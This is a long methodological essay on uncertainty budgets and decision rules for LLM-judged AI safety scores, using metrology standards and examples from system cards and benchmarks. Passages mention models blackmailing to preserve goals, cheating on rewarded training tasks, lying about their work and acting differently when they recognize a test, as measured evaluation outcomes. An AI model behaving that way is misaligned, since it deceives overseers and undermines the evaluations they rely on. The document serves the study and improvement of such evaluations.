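The example ignores interactions, and whether this matters depends on how the tester ran the pilot. The spread of the judge's ratings across items already includes the interaction between judge and item. The interaction between wording and judge shifts the mean, so that spread doesn't include it. If the tester measured the 0.12 by trying several wordings on the judge that scored the test, that figure already includes the interaction. If 0.12 is the effect of wording averaged over several judges, the interaction needs its own row in the budget. On Messing's safety items, the variance of this interaction was about 1.4 times the variance in judges' severity. The same ratio here would raise u from 0.312 to 0.43.

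The coverage factor also deserves a second look. Using k = 2 assumes that the tester knows the standard deviations well, which is false if the 0.25 came from three judges. The GUM's remedy is to calculate an effective number of degrees of freedom,

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / (u₁⁴/ν₁ + u₂⁴/ν₂ + …)

where each ν is the number of degrees of freedom behind that row, usually the number of observations minus one. With three judges and five wordings in the pilot, ν_eff is 4.7. Rounded down to 4, it gives k = 2.78 and U = 0.87 instead of 0.62. If all three judges rate the whole test, ν_eff rises to 10 and U falls to 0.51.

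Even ± 0.87 could be too narrow. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the standard deviation between judges was at least 0.58 points on the same scale. Using 0.58 instead of 0.25 would roughly double the combined u, to 0.61.

### The same scores as an estimate of human ratings

Most readers will take 2.60 as an estimate of how people would rate the chatbot, but the budget above does not cover all the uncertainty in that estimate. Its judge row allows for one judge being harsher than another, but not for a bias that all judges share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. Uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true pass rate far less than 95% of the time, except when that rate was near 50%.

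Suppose people also rate 64 other responses from the same chatbot, and the same judge scores them with the same wording. The human ratings average 0.10 points higher, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The tester also estimates that any change in the judge since that calibration lies within ±0.20 points.

| Source | Evaluation | Basis | u (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Type A | 1.8 ÷ √200 | 0.127 |
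| Repeated runs | Type A | 0.9 ÷ √200 | 0.064 |
| Correction of +0.10 | Type A | 1.2 ÷ √64 | 0.150 |
| Drift since calibration | Type B | 0.20 ÷ √3 | 0.115 |
| Combined, u_c | | Root sum of squares | 0.237 |
| Expanded, U | | 2 × 0.237 | 0.47 |

The corrected result is 2.70 ± 0.47. Rescoring the calibration set on the day of the test would remove the drift row and reduce u to 0.207.

The rows for wording and judge model have gone because the correction has taken over their job. Let b be everything that separates this judge, with this wording, from the human ratings. It includes the judge's severity, the effect of the wording and any bias common to all judges. Then, apart from sampling error,

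judge's mean on the test = human mean on the test + b

correction = human mean on the calibration set − judge's mean on the calibration set = −b

Adding the correction to the test mean removes b. If the tester had picked a judge that was 0.35 points more lenient, the test mean would have been 2.25 and the correction about +0.45, which again gives 2.70. The choice of judge no longer changes the result, so it adds no uncertainty. The size of b is still uncertain, but the 0.150 in the correction row already includes that uncertainty.

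Keeping the old rows as a precaution would raise u from 0.237 to 0.365 by counting the same uncertainty twice, once as ignorance of the judge's severity and again as the uncertainty in measuring it. Under JCGM's rule against double counting, a separately estimated component belongs in the budget only to the extent that its effect has not already contributed to the observed variation. The items row uses 1.8 instead of the raw 2.01 for the same reason.

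The old rows belong in the budget again if the correction no longer matches the test. If the tester rewords the prompt after calibration, the correction doesn't account for the effect of the new wording. If the calibration set came from another chatbot, the budget again needs a row for the interaction between judge and system. It also needs a row for the raters' severity if the same few people rated all 64 items.

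The second claim has the smaller uncertainty, even though it sounds more ambitious, because a tester can use 64 human ratings to estimate this judge's offset from people more precisely than they can guess its offset from other judges. If the differences between human and judge ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5, or if there were only 15 calibration items, the first claim would have the smaller uncertainty.

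### Whether ratings can be averaged

A more basic objection is that harm ratings may not have a meaningful mean. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2008) defines an ordinal quantity as one whose values can be put in order but not added or subtracted. Its examples include the hardness of metals and a patient's pain on a scale from zero to five. A harm rating of 6 is worse than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. If the steps differ, neither the mean nor any standard deviation in the budget has a clear meaning.

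The choice of spacing between ratings can reverse a comparison even when their order stays the same. Suppose half of system A's responses get a 2 and half get a 6, while all of system B's get a 5. A has the lower mean, 4 against 5. But if 6 is the lowest rating for instructions that work, someone might reasonably count it as 9 units of harm and leave 2 and 5 as they are. A's mean is then 5.5, and A looks more harmful than B.

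One reply is to define the measurand as the mean number of points under a stated rubric. The arithmetic is then sound, because points are ordinary numbers. Schools average essay marks on the same basis. But the reader still has to decide whether a difference of one point matters.

A tester can also report quantities that depend only on order, such as the share of responses rated 7 or higher. If 8 of the 200 responses reach 7, the share is 4%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points from items and repeated runs. The wording and judge rows need their own standard deviations in percentage points, which the tester can estimate from the same pilot. The share is imprecise, since 1.4 points is large relative to 4%, and it doesn't reflect differences among scores below 7.

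When comparing two systems, the tester can check the share of scores at or above each cut-off from 2 to 10. If system A never has the larger share, its mean is no higher than B's under any spacing of the scores that preserves their order, so the ordinal objection does not apply to the comparison. The objection still applies when each system has the larger share at some cut-offs, as in the example above, where A has the larger share at 6 and B at 5.

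Pairwise comparisons avoid assigning points. In simulations by Messing, ratings recovered the true order of items about as well as pairwise comparisons when judges used the scale properly. When the simulated judges squeezed their ratings towards the middle, the rank correlation with true quality fell from 0.46 to 0.43 for ratings but stayed at 0.50 for pairwise comparisons. A three-point scale lowered the correlation for ratings to 0.38. But pairwise comparisons are little help to a tester who has to check a fixed limit.

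### Correlated sources

The root sum of squares assumes that the sources are independent, and some pairs might not be. A tester who writes a strict prompt may also prefer a strict judge. JCGM warns that ignoring such dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions.

Correlations between rows can raise u by only a limited amount. A correlation of 0.5 between the wording and judge rows in the first budget would raise u from 0.312 to 0.357. If all four rows were perfectly correlated, u would be the sum of the rows, 0.56. A tester who can't estimate the correlations can at least report this upper bound.

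Correlation does more harm when a design relies on extra judges to reduce uncertainty. The design with three judges has u = 0.230 if their severities are independent draws from the acceptable set. If all three come from one developer and their severities have a correlation of 0.5, u rises to 0.271, which removes much of the benefit of the extra judges. A pilot using only those three would not reveal the problem, because similar judges differ little in severity.

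Overlap between the test and calibration sets is easier to handle. If the 64 calibration items had come from the 200 test items, the correction and the test mean would share some of their chance variation. A correlation of +0.3 or −0.3 between a judge's rating and its error would leave u between 0.22 and 0.25, compared with 0.237 for separate sets.

Ambiguous items create a subtler dependency because they are likely to be sensitive to both the wording and the judge. Messing simulated such items and fitted the usual model, which assumes that sensitivity is the same for every item. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 91% of the time however strong the effect was, and they did no better when it was absent, so the shortfall came from the small design of 30 items rather than the ambiguity. This is reassuring for ordinary data, but Messing did not test two kinds of data that safety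 tests often produce: outcomes that occur more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, and scores that form two clumps because a system either refuses or complies.

### What "harmful" means

JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. It treats this as the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that quantity can achieve. Repeating the measurement can't reveal it. For example, if a rubric doesn't say whether harm means the damage a response could cause or the help it adds beyond a web search, a judge may adopt one reading without saying so and apply it consistently. More runs will then give about the same mean, and a panel of judges may all adopt that reading too.

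The gap matters because people rarely use a score as a fact about particular responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a book chapter on evaluating AI, points out that someone who uses a score to certify a system as safe is treating it as a measure of a hidden property. The budget covers uncertainty in the score, but the score may not measure that property.

A tester can narrow the definition, for example to "mean points under version 3 of this rubric, as trained reviewers would apply it". This removes most of the definitional uncertainty from the stated result, but a reader who wants to know about harm then has to decide whether version 3 captures it.

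The tester can also estimate the vagueness from reviewers' lowest and highest defensible ratings and give it a row in the budget. Adding the 0.23 points from the earlier example to the second budget raises u from 0.237 to 0.331, and the result becomes 2.70 ± 0.66. This is reasonable when the readings differ a little and nobody has a strong reason to prefer one. It works badly when the readings are different concepts. If one rubric gives 1.5 and another gives 4.5, an interval centred on 3.0 describes neither score, and the tester should report two results.

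In an extreme case reported by Messing, three judges had to pick the more conservative of two political responses. Across different wordings and temperatures, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first response 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The average was 34%, but hardly any single configuration came near it. In a revised version of the experiment, even intervals that included judge and wording variance contained the average only 56% of the time. The likely reason is that the judges were forced to answer a question that usually had no answer. When Messing asked another model about the same pairs, it rated 85% of them ideologically indistinguishable. No interval could make that average meaningful, so the remedy was to change the question or allow ties.

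The choice of test cases can leave a similar gap. In Messing's example, a toxicity test with no coded hate speech can give a precise result for an incomplete version of toxicity. No row of the budget, including the item row, will show this. The spread of the items in a test doesn't indicate which kinds of item are missing, so only someone who knows the subject can spot the omission.

### A reporting template

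According to JCGM, a result should come with all the information needed for its intended use, in a form its recipient can understand. A judge's score therefore needs more than an interval. Messing's checklist for every study includes the exact prompt, the model's version and provider, the temperature and the number of repeats. For subjective criteria such as safety, it also includes the estimated variance components. The template below, which uses the second budget as an example, adds the measurand, the correction and whatever the budget leaves out.

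| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Mean harm rating (1 to 10) that trained reviewers would give under rubric version 3, for test cases like those used |
| Result | 2.70 ± 0.47, where U = 0.47 is an expanded uncertainty with k = 2, for about 95% coverage |
| Distribution | 8 of 200 responses rated 7 or higher by the judge, before correction |
| System under test | Exact version, settings and system prompt; date of the responses |
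| Items | 200 test cases; how the tester chose them; any groups of related cases |
| Judge | Exact model version and provider, full prompt, temperature, ratings per response, date of scoring |
| Unreadable replies | Number, and the rule for handling them |
| Correction | +0.10, from 64 other responses by the same system; who rated them, and when |
| Budget | Items 0.127, repeated runs 0.064, correction 0.150, drift 0.115, combined 0.237 |
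| Rows covered elsewhere | Judge model and prompt wording, both included in the correction |
| Correlations | None assumed; the test and calibration sets do not overlap |
| Not evaluated | Reviewers' shared severity; vagueness in the rubric; kinds of request missing from the test |
| Conditions for reuse | Same judge, prompt and system; drift limits of ± 0.20 still reasonable |

A short summary needs only the first two entries and the list of unevaluated sources of uncertainty. Readers who want to combine the score with other results also need the separate rows, because U alone doesn't show which errors two results share.

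The GUM advises giving an uncertainty to at most two significant digits, so "± 0.47" is enough, and "± 0.4736" would suggest more precision than the budget supports. Near the end of the scale, a symmetric interval can include impossible values. On a scale that starts at 1, a mean of 1.2 ± 0.5 would extend down to 0.7. In that case the tester should calculate an interval that stays within the scale, for example by resampling the items and the calibration set, and report both endpoints.

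## How safety evaluations report judge scores now

Developers publish most of their judged safety scores in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's main judged score comes from its "automated behavioral audit". The company has also released Petri, an open-source tool that works in much the same way, so outsiders can see how the score is produced.

### From a seed instruction to a headline

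An evaluation with Petri, as Anthropic describes it, has four steps.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language, for example to find out whether a model will blackmail someone to preserve its goals.
2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, turns the seed into a scenario and talks to the system under test. It plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach.
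3. A judge reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy.
4. The researcher averages the scores for each system.

In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed scenarios, mean scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44, and the charts included error bars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean score, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic cautioned that 111 scenarios are too few to explore many edge cases and advised users to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

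The audit for Claude Mythos 5.1 was far larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that each model went through about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. A judge scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, even irrelevant ones, so a conversation about personal finance also got a score for sexual content.

Including scenarios where a dimension doesn't matter dilutes its average score. Suppose a dimension matters in only 5% of scenarios and the transcripts from the rest all get a 1 out of 10. If the mean in the relevant scenarios rises from 2 to 5, the overall mean rises only from 1.05 to 1.20. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

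Launch announcements don't always repeat that warning. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The audit can support the comparison with Opus 4.8, but "low" is an absolute claim that depends heavily on which scenarios someone chose to write.

### The auditor needs a row too

The auditor reacts to what each system does, so two systems given the same seed end up in different conversations, whereas an ordinary test gives every system the same cases. Pairing the scores by seed still removes some of the variation due to shared difficulty, but less than it would with identical prompts.

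The auditor also adds a source of uncertainty that the budget for a simple harm rating didn't have. One auditor may be good at drawing out deception but poor at drawing out flattery. Like a judge's severity, this unevenness affects every session, so running more sessions won't average it away. It may differ between the systems being tested, if an auditor is better at provoking models from its own family than others. A tester could estimate the auditor's effect by running a few hundred seeds with a second auditor.

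For an audit of this size, the usual standard error is tiny. Suppose scores on a 1-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two sessions on each scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The clustered standard error is then

1.5/√4,100 × √(1 + 0.5) = 0.029 points

Anand's system-by-judge standard deviation on MT-Bench was about 0.31 on the same scale, more than ten times the sampling error. The figure for a behavioral audit is probably smaller, because most transcripts get the lowest score on most dimensions, which leaves judges little to disagree about. But even a tenth of Anand's value would match the sampling error.

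Large samples don't help much with very rare behavior either. A behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a 66% chance of never appearing in 4,100 sessions. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations.

### What the intervals in system cards cover

The September card also contains judged scores outside the audit, and it reports them unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card show how two other developers reported such scores in 2025, though current practice may differ. OpenAI reported the share of responses that an automated grader marked "not unsafe". Google reported changes in automated safety scores relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

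| Judged score | Interval | Judge named | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Petri pilot | Error bars | Not in the announcement | All models in one pilot |
| Anthropic, behavioral audit (September 2026) | Some differences called "within noise" | Not in the description of the method | Same number of sessions per model |
| Anthropic, awareness of being graded | 95% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same judge, matched tasks |
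| Anthropic, rewarded cheating in training | 95% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same judge, partly different tasks |
| Anthropic, lying about its own work | 95% | No | Same judge; all tasks and a shared subset |
| OpenAI, disallowed content (GPT-5) | None | No | Earlier models in the same table |
| Google, content safety (Gemini 3 Pro) | None | No | Previous model, with a warning about older cards |

The captions for the three 95% intervals don't list the sources of uncertainty included. The intervals probably reflect the limited number of training episodes. One judge graded every episode in each comparison, so the intervals can't include uncertainty from the choice of judge. The descriptions of these three scores don't mention testing other prompt wordings or correcting the scores against human labels.

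How much judge error matters depends on the claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of training episodes in a large group of coding tasks, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. If the judge wrongly flagged one honest episode in 2,000, false flags alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, which is most of Mythos 5.1's figure. The ranking would stay the same if the judge made this mistake equally often for every model, and subtracting 0.05 percentage points from each rate would widen the relative gap between Mythos 5.1 and the earlier models.

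The classifier for lying is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, so its rate of 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 is probably too low. Its rates are comparable across models only if it misses the same proportion of each model's lies. A newer model whose false reports were harder to spot would look more honest even if it lied just as often.

Omitting results that are "within noise" also makes the reported differences harder to interpret. The card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which pointed out that the text left out an audit observation. Anthropic replied that the observation was within noise. That is a reasonable basis for omitting one result. But with, say, 40 dimensions and a 5% significance test on each, an average of two would show significant differences by chance even if two models behaved identically. A reader who sees only the significant differences can't allow for this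 without knowing how many comparisons were made.

### Scores from different cards

The audit changes even if the judge stays the same. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports 2,300 sessions, about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 dimensions. By September the numbers of sessions and scenarios had nearly doubled. The mean score depends on the mix of scenarios, so a model that scored 1.8 in April and one that scored 1.8 in September may not be equally well behaved.

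The safe approach is to run the older models through the new audit, so that all the models can be compared directly in one card. In July 2026 Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. These rankings are consistent, but to combine their underlying numbers, a reader would need the judge's version and a set of transcripts scored for both cards.

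Google's 2025 card warned that its results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the evaluations had been improved. The warning helps readers avoid a false comparison but doesn't let them follow progress over several releases. Rescoring an anchor set would make that possible.

A judge comparing models from different developers may also favor its own family. In a May 2026 card, Anthropic put its comparisons with other companies' models in a separate section and used Petri for them. It has also tested whether Claude judges score transcripts more leniently when they are labeled as Claude's. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports a bias below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and a larger one for Haiku 4.5. A tester could enter the 0.2-point limit as a Type B uncertainty of 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 points. However,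 the experiment varied only what the judge was told about the author, so a judge might still favor Claude's writing style in unlabeled transcripts.

### When the system knows it is being tested

The interval around an audit score describes how the system behaved during the audit. Readers want to know how it behaves in use, which may differ if the system recognizes the test.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how their system card treats a model's awareness that it is being tested. An investigator model with tools for reading the audited model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the audited model's awareness of a test is connected to something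 it chose or did.

| System under test | Share of transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

If each share came from 4,100 independent transcripts, the seven-point rise from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the random choice of transcripts wouldn't explain it. The shares themselves are much less certain than the rise, because they depend on where the judge draws the line between a 5 and a 6, a fine distinction about how firmly internal evidence connects to an action. A slightly stricter judge might lower all four shares by several points.

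cheema's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behavior. A share of 43% doesn't supply one. Suppose awareness lowers the misalignment score of each affected transcript by one point. The mean would then be 0.43 points too low for Mythos 5.2 and 0.36 too low for Opus 5.5. The difference between the two would be off by only 0.07, but a claim that either model's misalignment is "low" would carry the full error, many times the 0.029 from sampling. If awareness has no effect on the score, the error is zero. The effect has to be measured, for instance by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the same scenarios again.

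### How AILuminate turns verdicts into grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that supplied Messing's safety items, reports a grade instead of a mean. In version 1.0, from December 2024, a group of evaluator models classified each response as violating or not violating the benchmark's safety standard. The share of violations determined the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system built from openly available models.

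| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

These definitions have no term for evaluator error. Comparing a system with a reference system cancels only part of this error, even though the same evaluators mark both. Suppose the evaluators catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe responses. If the reference system truly violates the standard 2% of the time and a new system 0.8%, the results are as follows.

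| | Reference system | New system | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.00% | 0.80% | 0.40 | Very good |
| Judged rate | 2.78% | 1.71% | 0.62 | Good |

False flags add nearly a full percentage point to both rates, which pulls the ratio toward 1. They would also put the top grade out of reach, because a system with no violations at all would still have a judged rate of 1%. Missed violations do no harm to the ratio as long as the evaluators miss the same share for both systems. If p is a judged rate and f is the rate of false flags, the corrected ratio is

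(p_new − f) / (p_reference − f)

and the evaluators' sensitivity drops out. With these figures it gives 0.71/1.78, or 0.40. A benchmark that grades by ratio therefore needs a very good estimate of f. For the top grade, where f has to be well below 0.1%, people would need to check thousands of safe responses.

The 0.1% limit is demanding even with perfect evaluators. The official test used 12,000 hidden prompts, so the limit corresponded to 12 responses. If a system's true rate were exactly 0.1%, its count would typically vary by three or four responses from one set of prompts to another, and it would have roughly even odds of meeting the limit.

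### What research papers disclose

Research papers often leave out more than system cards do. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 using search queries fixed in advance, then sampled 320 of them. Of the 312 that could be coded, 227 used a judge to compare systems.

| The paper | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
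| Pins a judge version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of presentation | 15.9% |

(A caption gives the total as 92 papers, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the total is 227.)

The 45.8% is generous because "any uncertainty" includes a standard deviation or a significance test. Most of those papers presumably report variation between items or runs, since only a fifth state whether the evaluation was run more than once. That fifth may also be an overestimate, because some papers report repeated calls that were made only to swap the order of the responses.

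A language model did the coding, so these percentages are themselves judge scores. As a check, Anand had a person code 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed on only one paper about whether the evaluation was repeated, but the person coded 73% of the papers as pinning the judge's version, compared with the model's 53%. The simple correction for a mean would add those 20 points to the overall figure of 38.8%, giving about 59% with a standard uncertainty of roughly 9 points. Much of the gap comes from the person's looser definition of a pinned version, so the problem lies at least as much in the measurand as in the coder. The share of papers that pin their judge could reasonably be put anywhere from two fifths to well over half.

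### Published gains and detectable differences

Leaving out an interval matters because the reported improvements are often small. Anand recovered 157 headline improvements from these papers. Sixty were on rating scales that could be converted to 0 to 5, 53 were win rates, and 44 were on scales with no clear conversion. Among the 60, the median improvement was 0.28 points, and a quarter were below 0.13.

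The only direct comparison is for MT-Bench, where Anand measured the smallest detectable difference as 0.54 points with one judge and all 80 questions. All 17 published improvements were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17 points. For win rates, 37 of the 53 improvements were smaller than the difference detectable with one judge, and 27 were smaller than the difference detectable with two.

Between 60% and 73% of the full set of 60 ratings fall below the limit, depending on which public benchmark is used to set the limit. Anand treats this range as an upper bound because most of those papers used tests of their own that nobody has measured.

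An improvement smaller than the detectable difference may still be real, but the test can't establish it. The MT-Bench limit is also high partly because it comes from the full nine-judge panel. If we use the ratio of variances for the six current judges and assume the variance between systems stays the same, the limit with unlimited questions falls from 0.48 to about 0.29.

The limit also allows for the choice of judge. For a paper that claims only a higher score from the judge it used, the system-by-judge term drops out. The remaining variances give

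1.96 × √(2 × 0.67/80) = 0.25 points

That limit is less than half of 0.54, but the median gain of 0.17 is still below it. The typical MT-Bench improvement is therefore too small to support even the narrow claim that one judge prefers the new system, though some larger improvements may be enough. Readers usually take such results to mean that the new system is better, so the wider limit of 0.54 seems the fairer test.

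When a standard one-judge evaluation compared pairs of identical systems, it declared a false difference only 2.5% of the time. Anand concludes from this that the problem is a lack of power, not false alarms. But a judge that is biased toward a system is equally biased toward an identical copy, so this check can't detect the system-by-judge error that matters most when the systems differ.

Anand also found that 40% of the improvements from papers stating both their judge and their item count exceeded the MT-Bench limit, compared with 24% of those from other papers. The two groups contained 35 and 25 papers, so the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance.

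### Requirements and advice

Some official documents are binding on developers, but the clearest requests for intervals come from advisory ones.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law, for large frontier developers | Published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results |
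| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, with commitments for companies that sign | Valid and reproducible evaluations, and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty |
| NIST's draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations (2026) | Advice | Statistical analysis that quantifies uncertainty |
| NAAIMES guidance (2026) | Advice | Checks of judges against human ratings, and standard errors or intervals |

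NIST's statistical report by Keller and colleagues is also advice.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic lists both the code and the California law among the regimes its compliance framework covers. The code's safety margin must account for the limits and uncertainties of the risk assessment, which makes it similar to what metrologists call a guard band. But the code does not list the components of uncertainty to include for a judge's score, so the size of the margin depends heavily on which ones a signatory counts. In the worked budget for a harm rating, including the prompt wording and the choice of judge more than doubled the interval.

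## Whether stated uncertainty would change a safety decision

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the worked example will release it only if its mean harm rating is at most 3.00. The judge's score was 2.60. The standard uncertainty was 0.142 points when it included only test items and repeated runs, and 0.312 points when it also included prompt wording and the choice of judge. Whether the extra uncertainty should delay the release depends on a decision rule, which is not part of any uncertainty budget.

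Laboratories use decision rules to certify products, and JCGM published a guide to them in 2012. The guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The developer's 3.00 is a tolerance limit, and the decision rule determines how far below it the measured score has to be.

### Simple acceptance and guard bands

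Simple acceptance, a widely used rule, sets both limits to the same value. The chatbot passes because 2.60 is below 3.00, and u does not affect the decision. Some passes will be false acceptances, where the true value is over the limit, and some failures will be false rejections, where the true value is within it. When a score is very close to the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

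The parties therefore usually agree on a maximum uncertainty as well. JCGM gives an example from legal metrology, where an instrument passes only if the expanded uncertainty is no more than a third of the largest permitted error. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) has a worked example of a similar "constrained" form of simple acceptance. A safety tester could likewise refuse to decide on any score whose U exceeds, say, 0.40. The full budget gives a U of 0.62, so the tester would then have to measure again.

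Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. The gap between them is the guard band. If T is the tolerance limit and y the measured score, the chance that the system meets the limit is

p = Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep the chance of false acceptance at or below 5%, the guard band has to be 1.645 × u. A common choice in industry is 2 × u, which keeps the chance at or below 2.3%.

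| | Items and repeated runs only | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uncertainty u | 0.142 | 0.312 |
| Chance that the true value exceeds 3.00 | 0.24% | 10% |
| Highest passing score, guard band of 1.645 × u | 2.77 | 2.49 |
| Highest passing score, guard band of 2 × u | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| Result for a score of 2.60 | Pass | Fail |

The chatbot and its responses are the same in both columns, so the two extra rows of the budget are enough to reverse the decision.

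These figures assume normally distributed errors and a tester who knew almost nothing about the chatbot beforehand (a flat prior). The normality assumption is doubtful when the judge row comes from a pilot with three judges. A t-distribution with the four degrees of freedom calculated earlier for this budget raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 10% to 13% and lowers the highest passing score from 2.49 to 2.33.

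The choice of a flat prior matters more. Suppose the true ratings of the developer's earlier chatbots averaged 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the new chatbot comes from the same population, combining that history with its score of 2.60 lowers the chance of exceeding the limit to 2.7%. If the earlier chatbots averaged 3.2, the chance is 24%. A developer with a good record would like to use it, but a new training method may make the record irrelevant. A flat prior at least avoids the dispute over whether the record still applies.

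JCGM also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant known bias. Zhu's judge erred almost entirely towards acceptance, so it would pass too many answers. A guard band calculated from random error wouldn't prevent this. In the worked example, correcting the score against human ratings gave 2.70 with u = 0.237. The corrected score also leaves a 10% chance of exceeding 3.00 and also fails, because the highest passing score is 2.61.

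### Who has to prove what

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Under guarded rejection, a product fails only if the measurement gives clear evidence that it is over the limit. In JCGM's example, police use a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver is speeding before they issue a ticket. In a 100 km/h zone, they therefore ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. Food inspectors screening for the steroid nandrolone, which has a threshold of 2.00 µg/L, may likewise treat a sample as suspect only at 2.37 µg/L or more.

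The three rules give the following limits for the chatbot, with 95% confidence for the two that use guard bands.

| Rule | Who bears the burden of proof | Highest score that allows release, u = 0.142 | Highest score that allows release, u = 0.312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | The developer must show that the system is within the limit | 2.77 | 2.49 |
| Simple acceptance | Neither side | 3.00 | 3.00 |
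| Guarded rejection | A critic must show that the system is over the limit | 3.23 | 3.51 |

Suppose the chatbot had scored 3.40. Guarded rejection would block its release with the smaller uncertainty but permit it with the larger one. Under guarded acceptance, a wider interval can only make release harder. So a regulator who asks developers to report intervals honestly, without saying who bears the burden of proof, can't predict whether the intervals will make releases more or less cautious.

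The choice depends on what each mistake costs. If a false acceptance costs A, a false rejection costs R and the chance that the system exceeds the limit is q, releasing it has an expected cost of qA and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Release is cheaper when

q < R/(A + R)

A developer who sets a 5% threshold is treating a false acceptance as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. The full budget put the chance of a false acceptance at 10%, so releasing the chatbot would mean treating a false acceptance as less than nine times as bad. JCGM leaves such choices to business or policy because they depend on consequences that can't be determined by measurement.

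Each rule also gives developers a reason to skew the budget. Under guarded acceptance they gain from a small u, which they can get by using more judges or by leaving out the judge row. Under guarded rejection they gain from a large u, so a careless test helps them. Whoever sets the rule should therefore specify which rows the budget must include before anyone runs the test.

Outside reviewers of AI risk reports have tended to put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without believing that the risk is high.

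### Scores that a budget can and cannot affect

For the invented chatbot, the choice between the two budgets changes the decision only if the score is between 2.49 and 2.77. Lower scores pass under both budgets, and higher scores fail under both. If the scores of successive systems were spread evenly from 2 to 4, about one in seven would fall in that range.

Stated uncertainty changes decisions more often when they compare two versions, because the differences are small. Suppose an update raises the mean harm rating from 2.50 to 2.60 on the same 200 items. The item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the judge's harshness varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.10. The increase then has a standard uncertainty of √(1.5²/200 + 2 × 0.10²), or 0.18, so there is about a 29% chance that the update made the chatbot no worse.

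Blocking the update on that evidence would be harsh, but a rule that blocks only statistically significant rises could let small rises accumulate. It would require a rise of 0.29 points, so five updates that each made the chatbot 0.10 points worse could all pass and together add half a point. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor would catch the accumulated rise.

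Another reason limits on the worst responses are sensitive to uncertainty is that they depend on few events. In the worked example, 8 of 200 responses, or 4%, were rated 7 or higher. If the limit is 5%, the chatbot passes under simple acceptance. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is about 7%, even if the judge rated every response correctly and the items are independent. If none of the 200 responses were harmful, the upper bound would be 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 responses, none of them harmful.

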